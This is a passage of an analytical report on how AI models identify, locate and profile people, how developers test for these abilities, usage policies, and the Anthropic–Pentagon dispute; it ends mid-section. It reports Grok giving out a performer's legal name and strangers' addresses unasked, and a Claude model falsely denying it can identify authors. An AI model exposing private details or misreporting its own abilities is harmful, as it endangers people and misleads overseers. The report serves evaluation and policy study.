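In February 2026, Grok revealed the legal name of the adult film performer known as Siri Dahl. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443* reports that Grok also gave her birthdate, and that nobody had asked for either. Dahl said she had worked to keep these details private. Impersonation accounts and stolen content reportedly appeared online under her legal name afterwards.

It is unclear where Grok got the details and how xAI responded. Dahl's account is good evidence that her name was not widely known, but it can't rule out an obscure record she had never seen. The source matters for preventing a repeat, because filtering search results could keep Grok from repeating a name it found on a web page but would not help if it had learned the name in training.

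OpenAI graded its own model on its own prompts, while outsiders tested Grok, so these cases cannot be used to compare the two companies precisely. A fairer test would give both systems the same names. But a request for a private person's home address is about the simplest case a privacy rule has to cover. OpenAI had a rule for such requests and tested its model's compliance before launch, while Grok answered them with little resistance.

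### Is this an incidental capability?

OpenAI trained deep research to search the web, using new browsing datasets and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for finding specific facts and for combining information from many websites into a report. The model learned to investigate private people without being trained to do so only if none of those tasks were about a private person. OpenAI describes the kinds of tasks it used but doesn't list the tasks themselves, so outsiders can't check.

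A search agent can learn to compile files on people even if none of its training tasks involved a private person, because a model that can research the history of a small company needs no new skill to research its owner. A developer can therefore predict this ability without testing for it, as OpenAI did. Face recognition is different, because a model can be good at describing pictures and still be unable to name a face, so its developer has to test whether it can. The developer of a search agent also can't remove the ability to compile files on people without damaging the research skill it meant to teach, so it has to restrict what people use the model for.

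The volunteer study is harder to classify because Paleka and colleagues designed their agent to write files on people, although the model inside it was not built for that purpose. By contrast, when Lermen and colleagues unmasked Hacker News users, they wrote that the ability "comes for free", since they had only prompted existing agents. Grok, an ordinary consumer product, gave out home addresses. These cases suggest that much of the ability lies in the general models. If so, keeping one agent's design secret will give people only limited protection.

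## How developers find out what their models can do

A developer can learn about a surveillance ability from its own tests, outside red teamers, pilot users, the public after release, or academic researchers. The table shows who first reported each ability described so far.

| Ability | First model known to show it | First reported by | When | Developer's published test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
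| Naming celebrities from their faces | CLIP | OpenAI | At release | Yes |
| Naming public figures in a chatbot | GPT-4V | OpenAI | Before general release | Yes |
| Identifying people by voice | GPT-4o (inferred from its imitations) | OpenAI | Before release | Refusals only |
| Recognising a city in a photograph | CLIP | OpenAI staff | After release | City test for GPT-4V, without figures |
| Locating some photographs within a few hundred metres | o3 | Users | Days after release | None in the card's image evaluations |
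| Guessing personal facts from posts | GPT-4 | Staab and colleagues | After release | None known |
| Naming the writer of a text | GPT-4, before its later training | janus | After release | None known |
| Identifying people from redacted interviews | Agents with web search | Li | After release | None known |
| Compiling a profile of a private person | Deep research | OpenAI | Before release | Rule-following only |
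| Giving out strangers' home addresses | Grok | Futurism | After release | None known |

OpenAI was the first to report five of the ten abilities in the table, and it had deliberately tested for four of them. For example, it expected a model trained on captions to learn names, so it tested CLIP on celebrities. Staff noticed the fifth, CLIP's recognition of cities, when they tried their own photographs. Outsiders reported the other five abilities, all after release. Developers can run tests without publishing the results, so the first to report an ability may not have been the first to know about it.

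### What each route can catch

Developers can test a model before release, but only for abilities that somebody has thought of. Outside red teamers can help think of more if they are free to explore. OpenAI recruited red teamers for GPT-4o in four phases, starting with 10 people who tested an early version that took only audio and text, and ending with 65 who used the finished phone app. It asked them for "exploratory capability discovery", and they covered geolocation and identifying people.

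Exploration can reveal an ability, but someone still has to measure how good the model is at it. OpenAI turned some of the red teamers' findings into quantitative tests, including the one for speaker identification. For GPT-4o's text and image abilities, OpenAI reported no risks beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. But when Luo and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025, it sometimes identified where photographs were taken far more precisely than OpenAI had thought GPT-4V could. The red teamers may have tried harder photographs, or OpenAI may have updated the model before the 2025 tests.

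Many outside testers examine only one kind of ability or risk. Before OpenAI released o3, METR tested how well it worked on its own, Apollo Research tested it for deception, and Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills. METR's work spanned 15 days. None of the three tests covered photographs, and users discovered what o3 could do with them within days of its release. Anthropic reports that the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working software exploits out of Claude Fable 5.1. Such testing is valuable for assessing hacking skills, but more hours of it would not reveal whether the model can recognise a face.

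Pilot users show a developer what people want from a model. The blind testers of Be My Eyes kept asking what people looked like, which OpenAI might not have learned from its own staff. The testers were less able to show how accurate the model was, because a blind user can't look at a picture to check whether the model has named the right person.

The public tries far more things with a model than any test team does. But people seldom report their failed attempts, and discovering an ability may itself cause harm, as when Grok revealed a performer's legal name.

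Academic researchers also count the failures, but they usually have to wait until a model is released. Desai and colleagues' paper on Claude Fable 5.2 is dated only 22 days after Anthropic released the model, and they informed Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing it. By then, anyone could already use the model to identify authors.

Tests of a released product reflect what the model refuses to do as well as what it can do. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports on 17 requests about targeting individuals, covering subjects such as home addresses and anonymous accounts. When asked about profiling people's politics, ChatGPT described a method and then said it "can't provide a runnable script". An audit like this shows what a model will explain, but not whether it could do the job itself or how often it would be right.

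### What system cards test and what they track

Some tests in system cards measure what a model can do, and others measure whether it responds properly to a request. For surveillance, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published the second kind. They test ability most thoroughly for the risks they list as severe, and surveillance is not on those lists.

| System card | Closest tests to surveillance | Severe risks tracked |
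| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | "Person Identification", "Ungrounded Inference" | "Biological and Chemical Capability", "Cybersecurity", "AI Self-improvement" |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None named in the executive summary | "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", "Risks from automated R&D in key domains", and the production of "non-novel" and "novel" chemical or biological weapons |
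| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | "Tracking and surveillance" conversations | Chemical and biological risks, AI research and development, alignment |

The o3 system card reports whether the model refuses to identify people from their faces. OpenAI also tested whether o3 would produce harmful content involving "highly-sensitive" and "extremely-sensitive" personal data, and it passed every time. The closest the card comes to testing ability is PersonQA, a set of questions about people, on which o3 scored 59%. Its section on safety challenges includes no tests of whether o3 can geolocate photos, identify authors from their writing or compile profiles of people. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them.

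The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 mentions neither these abilities nor face identification, though Anthropic may still have tested for them. The model's new safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check for forbidden subjects, which Anthropic (2026) lists as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. Fable 5.2, which named the reviewer for more than half of the ICML reviews, also came with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

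Anthropic tests how its models respond to users who want help with surveillance. In June 2026 it updated its "tracking and surveillance suite", a set of long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into helping. In the Opus 5.5 card, it reported that the new model had regressed on this subject. Anthropic also has a new suite for Fable 5.1 on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion, and one of the harms it covers is "profiling dissidents and activists". The suite has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and Anthropic counts even partial help as harmful.

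These scores can change without any change in ability. Across the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's single-question test, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to 5.3% of harmful requests through the programming interface and to 0.5% in the chat product. The model was the same, but in the chat product it had Anthropic's standing instructions. Opus 5.5 may likewise have done worse on surveillance because it became more willing to help, and the score does not measure whether it could find anybody.

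Anthropic treats hacking differently from surveillance. It gave Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, 250 attempts to build a software exploit, and the model succeeded in 245. It also measured skill at influence operations, using a "helpful-only variant" of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. It could measure surveillance abilities in the same way, even though they are incidental. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5's hacking skill also "likely emerges from its general capabilities", and it still tests for that skill.

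Developers need to measure surveillance abilities to judge how serious the risk is, so they don't have to decide first whether surveillance belongs on their lists of severe risks. There is a reasonable case for leaving it off, since these lists are for catastrophes, and identifying an anonymous peer reviewer isn't comparable to helping someone build a biological weapon. Paleka and colleagues would answer that the danger comes from the number of people who can be profiled, because without legal limits, cheap profiling gives governments "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* argues that people have discussed Claude Mythos mainly as a matter of cybersecurity, although it also raises questions about personal data and surveillance.

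### Why tests miss abilities

Testers usually start from a list of harms, so they can fail to measure an ability that fits no item on the list. The image tests in the o3 card, for example, did not measure how well the model could work out where a photograph was taken. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly depends on threat models, which are descriptions of how a particular harm could happen. Its argument on misalignment includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient". If there is no threat model for surveillance, developers don't have to make that claim about it.

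A list of harmful requests can also miss requests that look harmless but cause harm. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reports that the agent built by Lermen and colleagues named scientists from the Anthropic interviews without needing special tricks to get around safeguards. Anthropic's influence suite goes some way towards testing for this by including harmful projects that look like ordinary work, such as sorting posts or structuring data.

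Models also give misleading accounts of their abilities. According to one user's paraphrase of a refusal, Claude Opus 4.8 said that it could not identify authors and that reports of earlier versions doing so were mistaken or manipulative. Yet the same model identified a blogger from 500 words of an unpublished post. A tester who believed the refusal would have recorded that the model lacked the ability.

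An answer can mislead developers about a model's abilities more subtly than a refusal does. In 151 cases in the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 analysed a text at length and concluded that its author was "anonymous", usually citing a lack of evidence. Counting every kind of non-answer, it named nobody for 6.9% of the texts. In some of these cases the model must have been unable to identify the author, but a score that counts non-answers together with wrong names can't show whether the model couldn't identify an author or withheld the name.

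Asking a model to rate how familiar it is with writers' names reveals most, but not all, of the writers it can identify. About 90% of Opus 5.5's correct identifications were of writers whose names it had rated at least 1.5 out of 3 for familiarity. For Gemini 4 Argon the share was 79%. A developer who tested only names rated that highly would therefore miss about a tenth of Opus 5.5's successes and about a fifth of Gemini 4 Argon's.

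Test results also depend on the model's settings. Fable's default reasoning effort is "high", one step below the maximum. On Reddit comments by people it had a little information about, it named 18.0% of the writers at the default setting and 38.2% at the maximum. Opus 5.5 went from 12.9% at its default to 33.6% at the maximum. The groups of accounts were small, but the gains are large, and a tester who used only the defaults would have seen less than half the rate that either model reached at the maximum. The wording of the request and the product in which the model runs can matter as much, as the refusals in Claude Code showed.

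Even with the same settings, a single run is a poor test of what a model can infer about one person. Across five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable's overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but for about one comment in eight it was right in some runs and wrong in others. Two people who each test the same text once can therefore get opposite results.

An elicitation gap is testers' term for the difference between what a model can do and what a test brings out. In its remarks on o3, METR warned that tests of a finished model give only limited assurance and that testers may need to allow for "known elicitation gaps". The problem also affects risks that developers do track. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's judgement that its latest model falls short of the higher threshold for biological weapons. But he expects that someone will eventually find a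 way around such models' present weaknesses, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's method would catch that in advance.

For abilities that depend on stored knowledge of people, the choice of testers matters more than any setting. Six people gave Desai and colleagues peer reviews they had written privately. Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of 71% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior contributors, and 14% of those by the other four. If only those four had taken part, the model would have looked mediocre. Claude couldn't name Kelsey Piper's friends, so if they had been the only testers, they would have found no sign of the ability.

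A small panel of ordinary people can easily miss an ability. Suppose a model can recognise 4% of little-known writers, which is a very large number of people. If 20 such writers each test it on themselves, the chance that it recognises none of them is 0.96²⁰, or 44%. The panel would need 74 writers to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### What a standing test would need

A developer could avoid many of these gaps by running the same test on every new model before release. Desai and colleagues did something similar for the skill of telling AI writing from human writing. They gave 860 documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026, and asked each model whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas, and which had written the prose. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of the documents, GPT-5.2 for 59%, and the best current models for about 91%. Among the 61 models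 with a score on a general index of capability, the correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.94. Testing successive models on naming people would show whether that ability was rising smoothly with general capability or jumping ahead of it.

Testers must know the answers, and the answers must not be in the training data. Private texts are best for comparing models over time, because testers can reuse them as long as they stay private. In the ICML study, for example, only one researcher handled the reviews to protect them, and he ran the open-weight model only on hosts that promised to keep no data.

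Testing on newly written texts helps check that the private ones haven't leaked into the training data. Ideally, the new texts date from after the model's release, because the published cutoff usually covers only pretraining and later stages may use newer material. A developer testing before release can instead collect new texts once training is finished.

Volunteers should also take new photographs for the test, in the sort of places where people live. Holiday pictures would overstate the model's ability to locate photographs, and pictures of random stretches of road would understate it. The set should cover several countries and towns of different sizes, because models tend to place Korean photographs in Seoul.

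Tests of profiling need subjects who have agreed to be profiled. 爱范儿 reports that the volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues gave informed consent after an ethics review. Lin, Pi and colleagues go further in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, using only public data that the subject has authorised. This gives relatives and former partners more protection, but it probably also makes the agent look less capable, because it can't use what other people have posted about the subject.

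Testing models on invented people avoids the problem of consent. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tests models on surveillance and crime investigation in a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania. In one of its comparisons, all 16 models scored 1.00, the highest score given, on linking accounts and on reconciling number plates, so these tasks are now too easy to show any difference between models. Only five scored 1.00 on re-identifying a person. Tests on simulated residents also can't show whether a model recognises real people from its training, so they can only supplement the other kinds of test.

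The subjects should range from celebrities to people with almost no presence online, and the developer should publish a score for each group, because an average mostly reflects who was in the sample. Fame may not make people easier to identify in every task. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes an attempt to identify people in search records that had supposedly been made anonymous under an EU law. The testers found suspected matches for 2.0% of the 98,501 people they targeted. They found six among 1,768 professionals and none among 125 famous people. The result for famous people is weak evidence, because at the overall rate a group of 125 would produce no matches about one time in twelve. The low rate among professionals is more striking, although the testers used different methods on different groups.

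That test also shows why testers should establish the correct answers beforehand. The testers had to send their suspected matches to Alphabet, Google's parent company, for checking. Alphabet's threshold was ten suspected matches, which neither the professionals nor the famous people reached. The rate of suspected matches was 2.86% without a final manual review and 0.45% with one. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell how much of that difference came from false matches.

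Finally, the test should measure ability and behaviour separately. Testing a version without refusal training, at its highest reasoning effort and with several wordings of each request, would show roughly what a determined attacker could get. Testing the version meant for release would show how much of that an ordinary user could get. For both versions, the results should include how often the model gives the right name, gives a wrong name or doesn't answer.

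Cost is a minor obstacle. At the three cents per answer that Desai and colleagues paid, 1,000 texts with five attempts on each of two versions would cost about $300, though maximum effort would cost more. Files on 50 volunteers at $100 each would cost $5,000. Finding volunteers who will each read and check a 12,800-word file is harder.

Outsiders could hold the test answers while the developer gives them early access to the model, so that neither has to trust the other completely. Anthropic already does this kind of thing for the severe risks it tracks. It gives outside evaluators different versions of its models, including ones without harmlessness training, and uses their findings in deciding whether to launch.

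## How developers decide whether to restrict an ability

OpenAI and Anthropic have trained models not to name people they recognise by face, and OpenAI has done the same for voices. Both companies' models still usually answer when asked where a photograph was taken or who wrote a text. Giving a correct address or author's name can do as much harm as naming someone from their face, so the severity of the harm alone can't explain the difference.

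### What developers have said

When OpenAI held back face recognition in 2023, it cited consent laws, mistaken identities and bias. The consent laws cover biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour that can identify someone. They seem to have mattered a good deal, since Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* lists them first. For voices, OpenAI cited the privacy of people who aren't public figures.

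For photographs, OpenAI doubted the ability in 2023 but called it useful in 2025. It was stricter with deep research, which it gave new privacy training before launch.

In each of these statements, a developer justifies a single decision. None compares recognizing a face with locating a street scene or identifying the author of an unsigned text, so the reasons given below for treating these abilities differently are mostly outsiders' inferences.

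### Harm, benefit and the tools people already have

Severity is a reason to restrict face recognition, photo geolocation and authorship identification, because each can lead to serious harm. Understanding AI gives an example of face recognition in which a woman in a bar refuses to give a stranger her number, and he photographs her, finds out who she is and turns up at her home the next day. A violent partner already knows the name and face of the woman who fled him, but geolocation could reveal her new street from a photograph. A government that wants to arrest a pseudonymous critic could use the critic's writing to find their name.

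The models usually fail on such people. o3 came within 564 metres on about 15% of the Californian photographs, and Fable 5.2 named only one of 47 Reddit commenters who had no earlier posts in the forum. These failures are less reassuring for photographs, because a stalker may have many of the same person. If each of ten pictures had an independent 14.7% chance of yielding a precise guess, the chance of at least one precise guess would be about 80%. The real figure is probably lower because one person's pictures tend to share clues, and the stalker would still have to work out which guess was right. For prose, the failures are reassuring for a whistleblower who has never published anything, but not for a dissident who wrote under their own name for years before going underground.

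These abilities also benefit some people. Blind users want to know who is in front of them, reporters need to check where someone filmed a video, and police have used Clearview to identify child molesters and bank robbers. But these people seldom bear the risk. A developer could also help many of them by giving access only to approved users, though a large broadcaster would get approval much more easily than a freelance reporter. The benefits don't explain which abilities developers have restricted. They restricted face recognition rather than photo location, even though a blind person's claim to recognise a friend is at least as strong as a tourist's wish to find out where an old holiday photo was taken.

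Another argument against restriction is that a chatbot's refusal protects nobody if a stalker can get the same answer elsewhere. For example, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said of face recognition in 2011, "We built that technology, and we withheld it". Clearview released its own version several years later. It agreed in 2022 to stop selling to individual customers in the United States, but other startups have since offered similar tools to the public.

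The availability of other tools does not explain which abilities developers have restricted. Purpose-built systems still beat general models at matching faces, but they have probably lost their lead at locating photographs, and the older methods for identifying who wrote an unsigned text need a list of suspects. If developers had started with the abilities where other tools are weakest, they would have restricted location and authorship first and worried less about faces. Restricting a general model can also matter where a specialised tool exists, because a free chatbot reaches people who would never look for that tool.

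### Telling requests apart, and the demand for answers

A rule about naming faces is fairly easy to write, because the picture contains a face and the user asks who it is. A rule about location is harder, because a stalker and a tourist can send the same picture with the same question, and a model may mention a place without being asked because a good description includes it. Authorship is also hard, since a scholar with an old pamphlet and a manager with an anonymous complaint can both ask who wrote a text. This difficulty probably explains much of the pattern in which abilities developers restrict.

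Developers restricted face identification before they had a perfect rule. OpenAI's early rule stopped GPT-4V from naming Alan Turing, and the company accepted that drawback. It could accept a similar drawback for location by letting a model name the city but not the street when a picture shows somebody's home. Like the face rule, this would annoy some users who have good reasons for asking.

A reader of Understanding AI proposed a better rule for face recognition, which would allow it when the user supplies the collection of known faces and forbid it when the company does. An app could then tell a blind user which friend had walked in, but it couldn't identify a stranger. The same rule would fail for identifying who wrote a text. If a manager supplied writing samples from ten employees and asked which of them wrote a complaint, the rule would allow the request, even though a restriction ought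 to stop it.

Commercial demand may also explain why developers leave geolocation unrestricted. OpenAI was demonstrating geospatial uses within a month of the o3 craze, and a model that avoided all talk of places would be worse at describing pictures. A developer loses much less when its model refuses to name strangers. Still, demand can't be the whole explanation, because police forces also want face recognition and companies have refused to provide it. Microsoft and Amazon stopped letting police use their face recognition in 2020. Microsoft later barred US police departments from using OpenAI's models for face recognition through its Azure cloud service, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

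### The law on bodies, scenery and prose

Faces and voices also carry a legal risk that scenery and prose mostly don't. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as personal data that comes from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. A photograph of a face is biometric data only if it undergoes such processing. An organisation may process biometric data to identify a person only with explicit consent or under one of a few other exceptions. Describing a man's coat and working out his name from his face can therefore fall under different rules.

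Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is narrower but easier to enforce. A company must inform people in writing and obtain their written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, and people can sue it themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* puts the penalty at $1,000 to $5,000 per violation and notes that Facebook settled one class action for $650 million in 2021. Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that repeated collection from one person by the same method counts only once. Even so, a company that scanned a million people's faces without consent could owe $1 billion at the lower rate. Users have already brought claims under this law against OpenAI and Prisma Labs, an app maker, according to Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?*

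The EU's AI Act adds bans, which took effect in February 2025. One prohibits using AI to build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. It is debatable whether this ban could apply to a general-purpose model, which has no such database but has parameters that link some faces to names. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

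Police may not identify people remotely and in real time in public places, with three exceptions that OpenAI summarises for its customers. They may do so to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to identify suspects in certain crimes. The ban does not cover searching recorded footage or asking a chatbot about a stranger as a private person.

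None of these bans is about working out where a photograph was taken or who wrote a text. The Illinois law explicitly excludes writing samples and photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers. The GDPR reaches further, because a guess about where an identifiable person lives, or what they wrote anonymously, is still personal data, and a company needs a legal basis for processing it. But that basis need not be consent, and the GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal purposes. Someone could argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic and that using it to name an author is biometric identification. If a court agreed, developers would have as much reason to restrict identifying authors as recognising faces. For now, the main legal risk probably falls on users who locate a photograph or identify an anonymous author and then use that information to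 stalk or harass someone.

The law fits the pattern better than severity or the availability of other tools, since the Illinois law covers voices and faces. But it doesn't force a developer to refuse. Google faces the same laws as OpenAI, yet Gemini readily names public figures. Refusing may not solve the legal problem either. Biometric Update reports an argument that Grok's image feature breaks the law by processing the biometric data of people who have not consented, regardless of who operates it. If that is right, processing a face could break the law even if the model never names the person.

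### Usage policies in late 2026

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, regardless of which requests the model refuses. The four policies compared here are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the policy that xAI now publishes under the name SpaceXSI (2026). The date for Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents.

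| Policy | Biometric identification | Tracking and surveillance | Unmasking authors and locating people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | No face databases without the subjects' consent; no real-time remote identification in public | No monitoring or profiling with private information without authorisation | No specific rule |
| Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 | No face recognition to track or target people without consent | No tracking of location, movements, online activity or associations without consent | Forbidden if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm |
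| Google, last modified 17 December 2024 | No use of biometrics without legally required consent | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No specific rule |
| SpaceXSI (xAI), effective 14 August 2026 | No specific rule | No stalking or violation of privacy | No doxing, meaning the exposure of someone's private details |

OpenAI's list follows the AI Act closely. Like the Act, it forbids inferring emotions at work or school and predicting crime from profiling alone. Its rule on real-time identification goes further than the Act's because it applies to every customer, not just the police. OpenAI's general ban on compromising people's privacy could also cover identifying an anonymous writer, but customers have to infer this. Google's rule on biometrics adds little where the law doesn't require consent, and Google reserves the right to make exceptions when the public benefit substantially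 outweighs the harm.

Of the four developers, only Anthropic explicitly addresses pseudonymous accounts. Its rule depends on the user's purpose and exempts journalism that doesn't serve a forbidden purpose. Judging by purpose seems a sensible way to separate a reporter from a stalker, but a model that is given 300 words and asked who wrote them usually has no evidence of the user's purpose. Someone who unmasks a writer out of curiosity and then posts the name may also do harm without intending to.

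Developers set separate rules for governments. A 2025 version of OpenAI's policy required approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the current version also requires it for law enforcement. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for monitoring in police investigations, but says it may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In 2026 a public dispute arose over the terms of one such contract.

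### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US defence department, since renamed the Department of War, started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In a January 2026 memorandum, quoted in The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026), the department called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

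Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the surveillance exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but objected that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI could combine these "scattered, individually innocuous" records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

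Search agents used this same skill, on poorer data, to write files on volunteers. Schneier, in *AI and Spying*, argues more generally that mass spying has always been limited because people had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, cites an Atlantic report that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' GPS movements, card payments and Google searches.

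The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", Newsday reported. He wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", according to AP. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose" in a post reproduced by Techyes' *Pentagon designates anthropic supply chain risk ai standoff* (2026).

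The two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance". If all of it is illegal, as Parnell said, then a contract limited to lawful uses already excludes it, and Anthropic's exception would not restrict the department any further. Amodei was worried about mass surveillance that is legal, such as analysing purchased records, which a contract for "all lawful purposes" would permit and the exception would prohibit.

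The best argument for the Pentagon concerns who should decide. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. That answers much of the argument, because a company that refuses to sell something hasn't stopped the government from getting it elsewhere. The answer is weaker if only a few companies can supply the technology and they all refuse.

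Hegseth announced on 27 February that the Department of War would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department confirmed this to the company on 4 March. It then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

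Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Press Rundown reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s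 Case Next?*

OpenAI had meanwhile made its own agreement with the department and announced that it too would not allow mass domestic surveillance. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could have won terms that Anthropic was punished for seeking. The wording may be part of the answer. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes an addition to the agreement saying that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. EFF objects that the government reads such legal phrases loosely. An OpenAI executive also reportedly said that the contract did not cover the covert intelligence work that worried many critics (Fortune, 2026).

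OpenAI later published principles that rule out supporting "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people at home, as well as using AI to retaliate against them for exercising their rights. Analysing legally purchased location records was Amodei's main example of what Anthropic wanted to exclude, but it might count as authorised under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI also says in the principles that democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

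Anthropic put its limit on surveillance in its contract, which is a sensible place for it because a contract can address scale and legal authority directly. Whether surveillance is "mass" depends on how many people it covers, and a model summarising one person's records has no way to detect whether the request is the only one or one of ten million. It also can't easily check whether an agency has a warrant. But the developer can't act on a breach of contract until it finds out about it, which is difficult on a classified network. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that its view of highly sensitive work may be limited, and it calls for oversight by government officials who have access, supported by audit logs where the risk is high.

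Outside oversight may also be limited. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In Britain, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that the government exempts intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules.

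## How well restrictions by developers work

Contracts and usage policies set out what customers may do, but developers have to change the model or the service around it to enforce those rules. Developers can filter the training data, remove knowledge after training, train the model to refuse, check requests and answers with a separate program, blur pictures, or monitor accounts.

### Two rates

Judging how well a restriction works requires two measurements. The refusal rate is the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses, and the answer rate is the share of permitted requests that it answers. A model that refuses everything has a refusal rate of 100% and an answer rate of 0%. A model that refuses nine in ten requests at random has rates of 90% and 10%. In both cases the rates add up to 100%, so a restriction separates permitted requests from forbidden ones only if the sum is above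 100%.

A model that refuses 98% of forbidden requests, about the rate OpenAI reported for faces with GPT-4V and voices with GPT-4o, would still answer 20,000 out of a million. If users were asking where photographs were taken, and the model was as accurate as o3 was in California, about 3,000 of those answers would be within 564 metres of the right place.

Suppose users also make nine million harmless requests that look similar, and the model answers 83% of them, as GPT-4o did in the voice test. It wrongly refuses the other 1.53 million, more than the 980,000 forbidden requests it stops. If a more cautious version refused one percentage point more of each kind, it would prevent another 10,000 forbidden answers and lose another 90,000 harmless ones. That may be justified when the forbidden answer is a home address but not when it is an actor's name.

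### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter training data to remove material that teaches an unwanted ability before the model learns from it. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On one of two tests of knowledge about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

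Models trained on data filtered to remove certain facts could still use those facts when a passage in the prompt contained them. This seriously limits filtering as a safeguard against surveillance. A search agent compiles a file on someone from pages it has just read, so filtering names out of its training data would hardly affect its ability to do this.

Filtering should work better against abilities that depend on memory, such as naming faces. The CLIP experiment by Hintersdorf and colleagues was in effect a small test of this, and its models almost never named the celebrities left out of their training data. But a general model trained on captions without names could not identify the president in a news photograph. Names are also harder to filter out than material on biological weapons, which has a distinctive vocabulary. The names of people and places appear throughout ordinary writing,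 so dropping every document that contains one would remove much of the web.

A finer filter could delete the name and keep the rest of the caption. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents, and that it becomes more effective as models grow. The paper still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because its classifier removes text about a subject, which is not quite the same as the text that produces a dangerous ability. For geolocation the two are hard to separate, because a model that knows what Lisbon's pavements look like can recognise a photograph of Lisbon.

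### Removing knowledge afterwards

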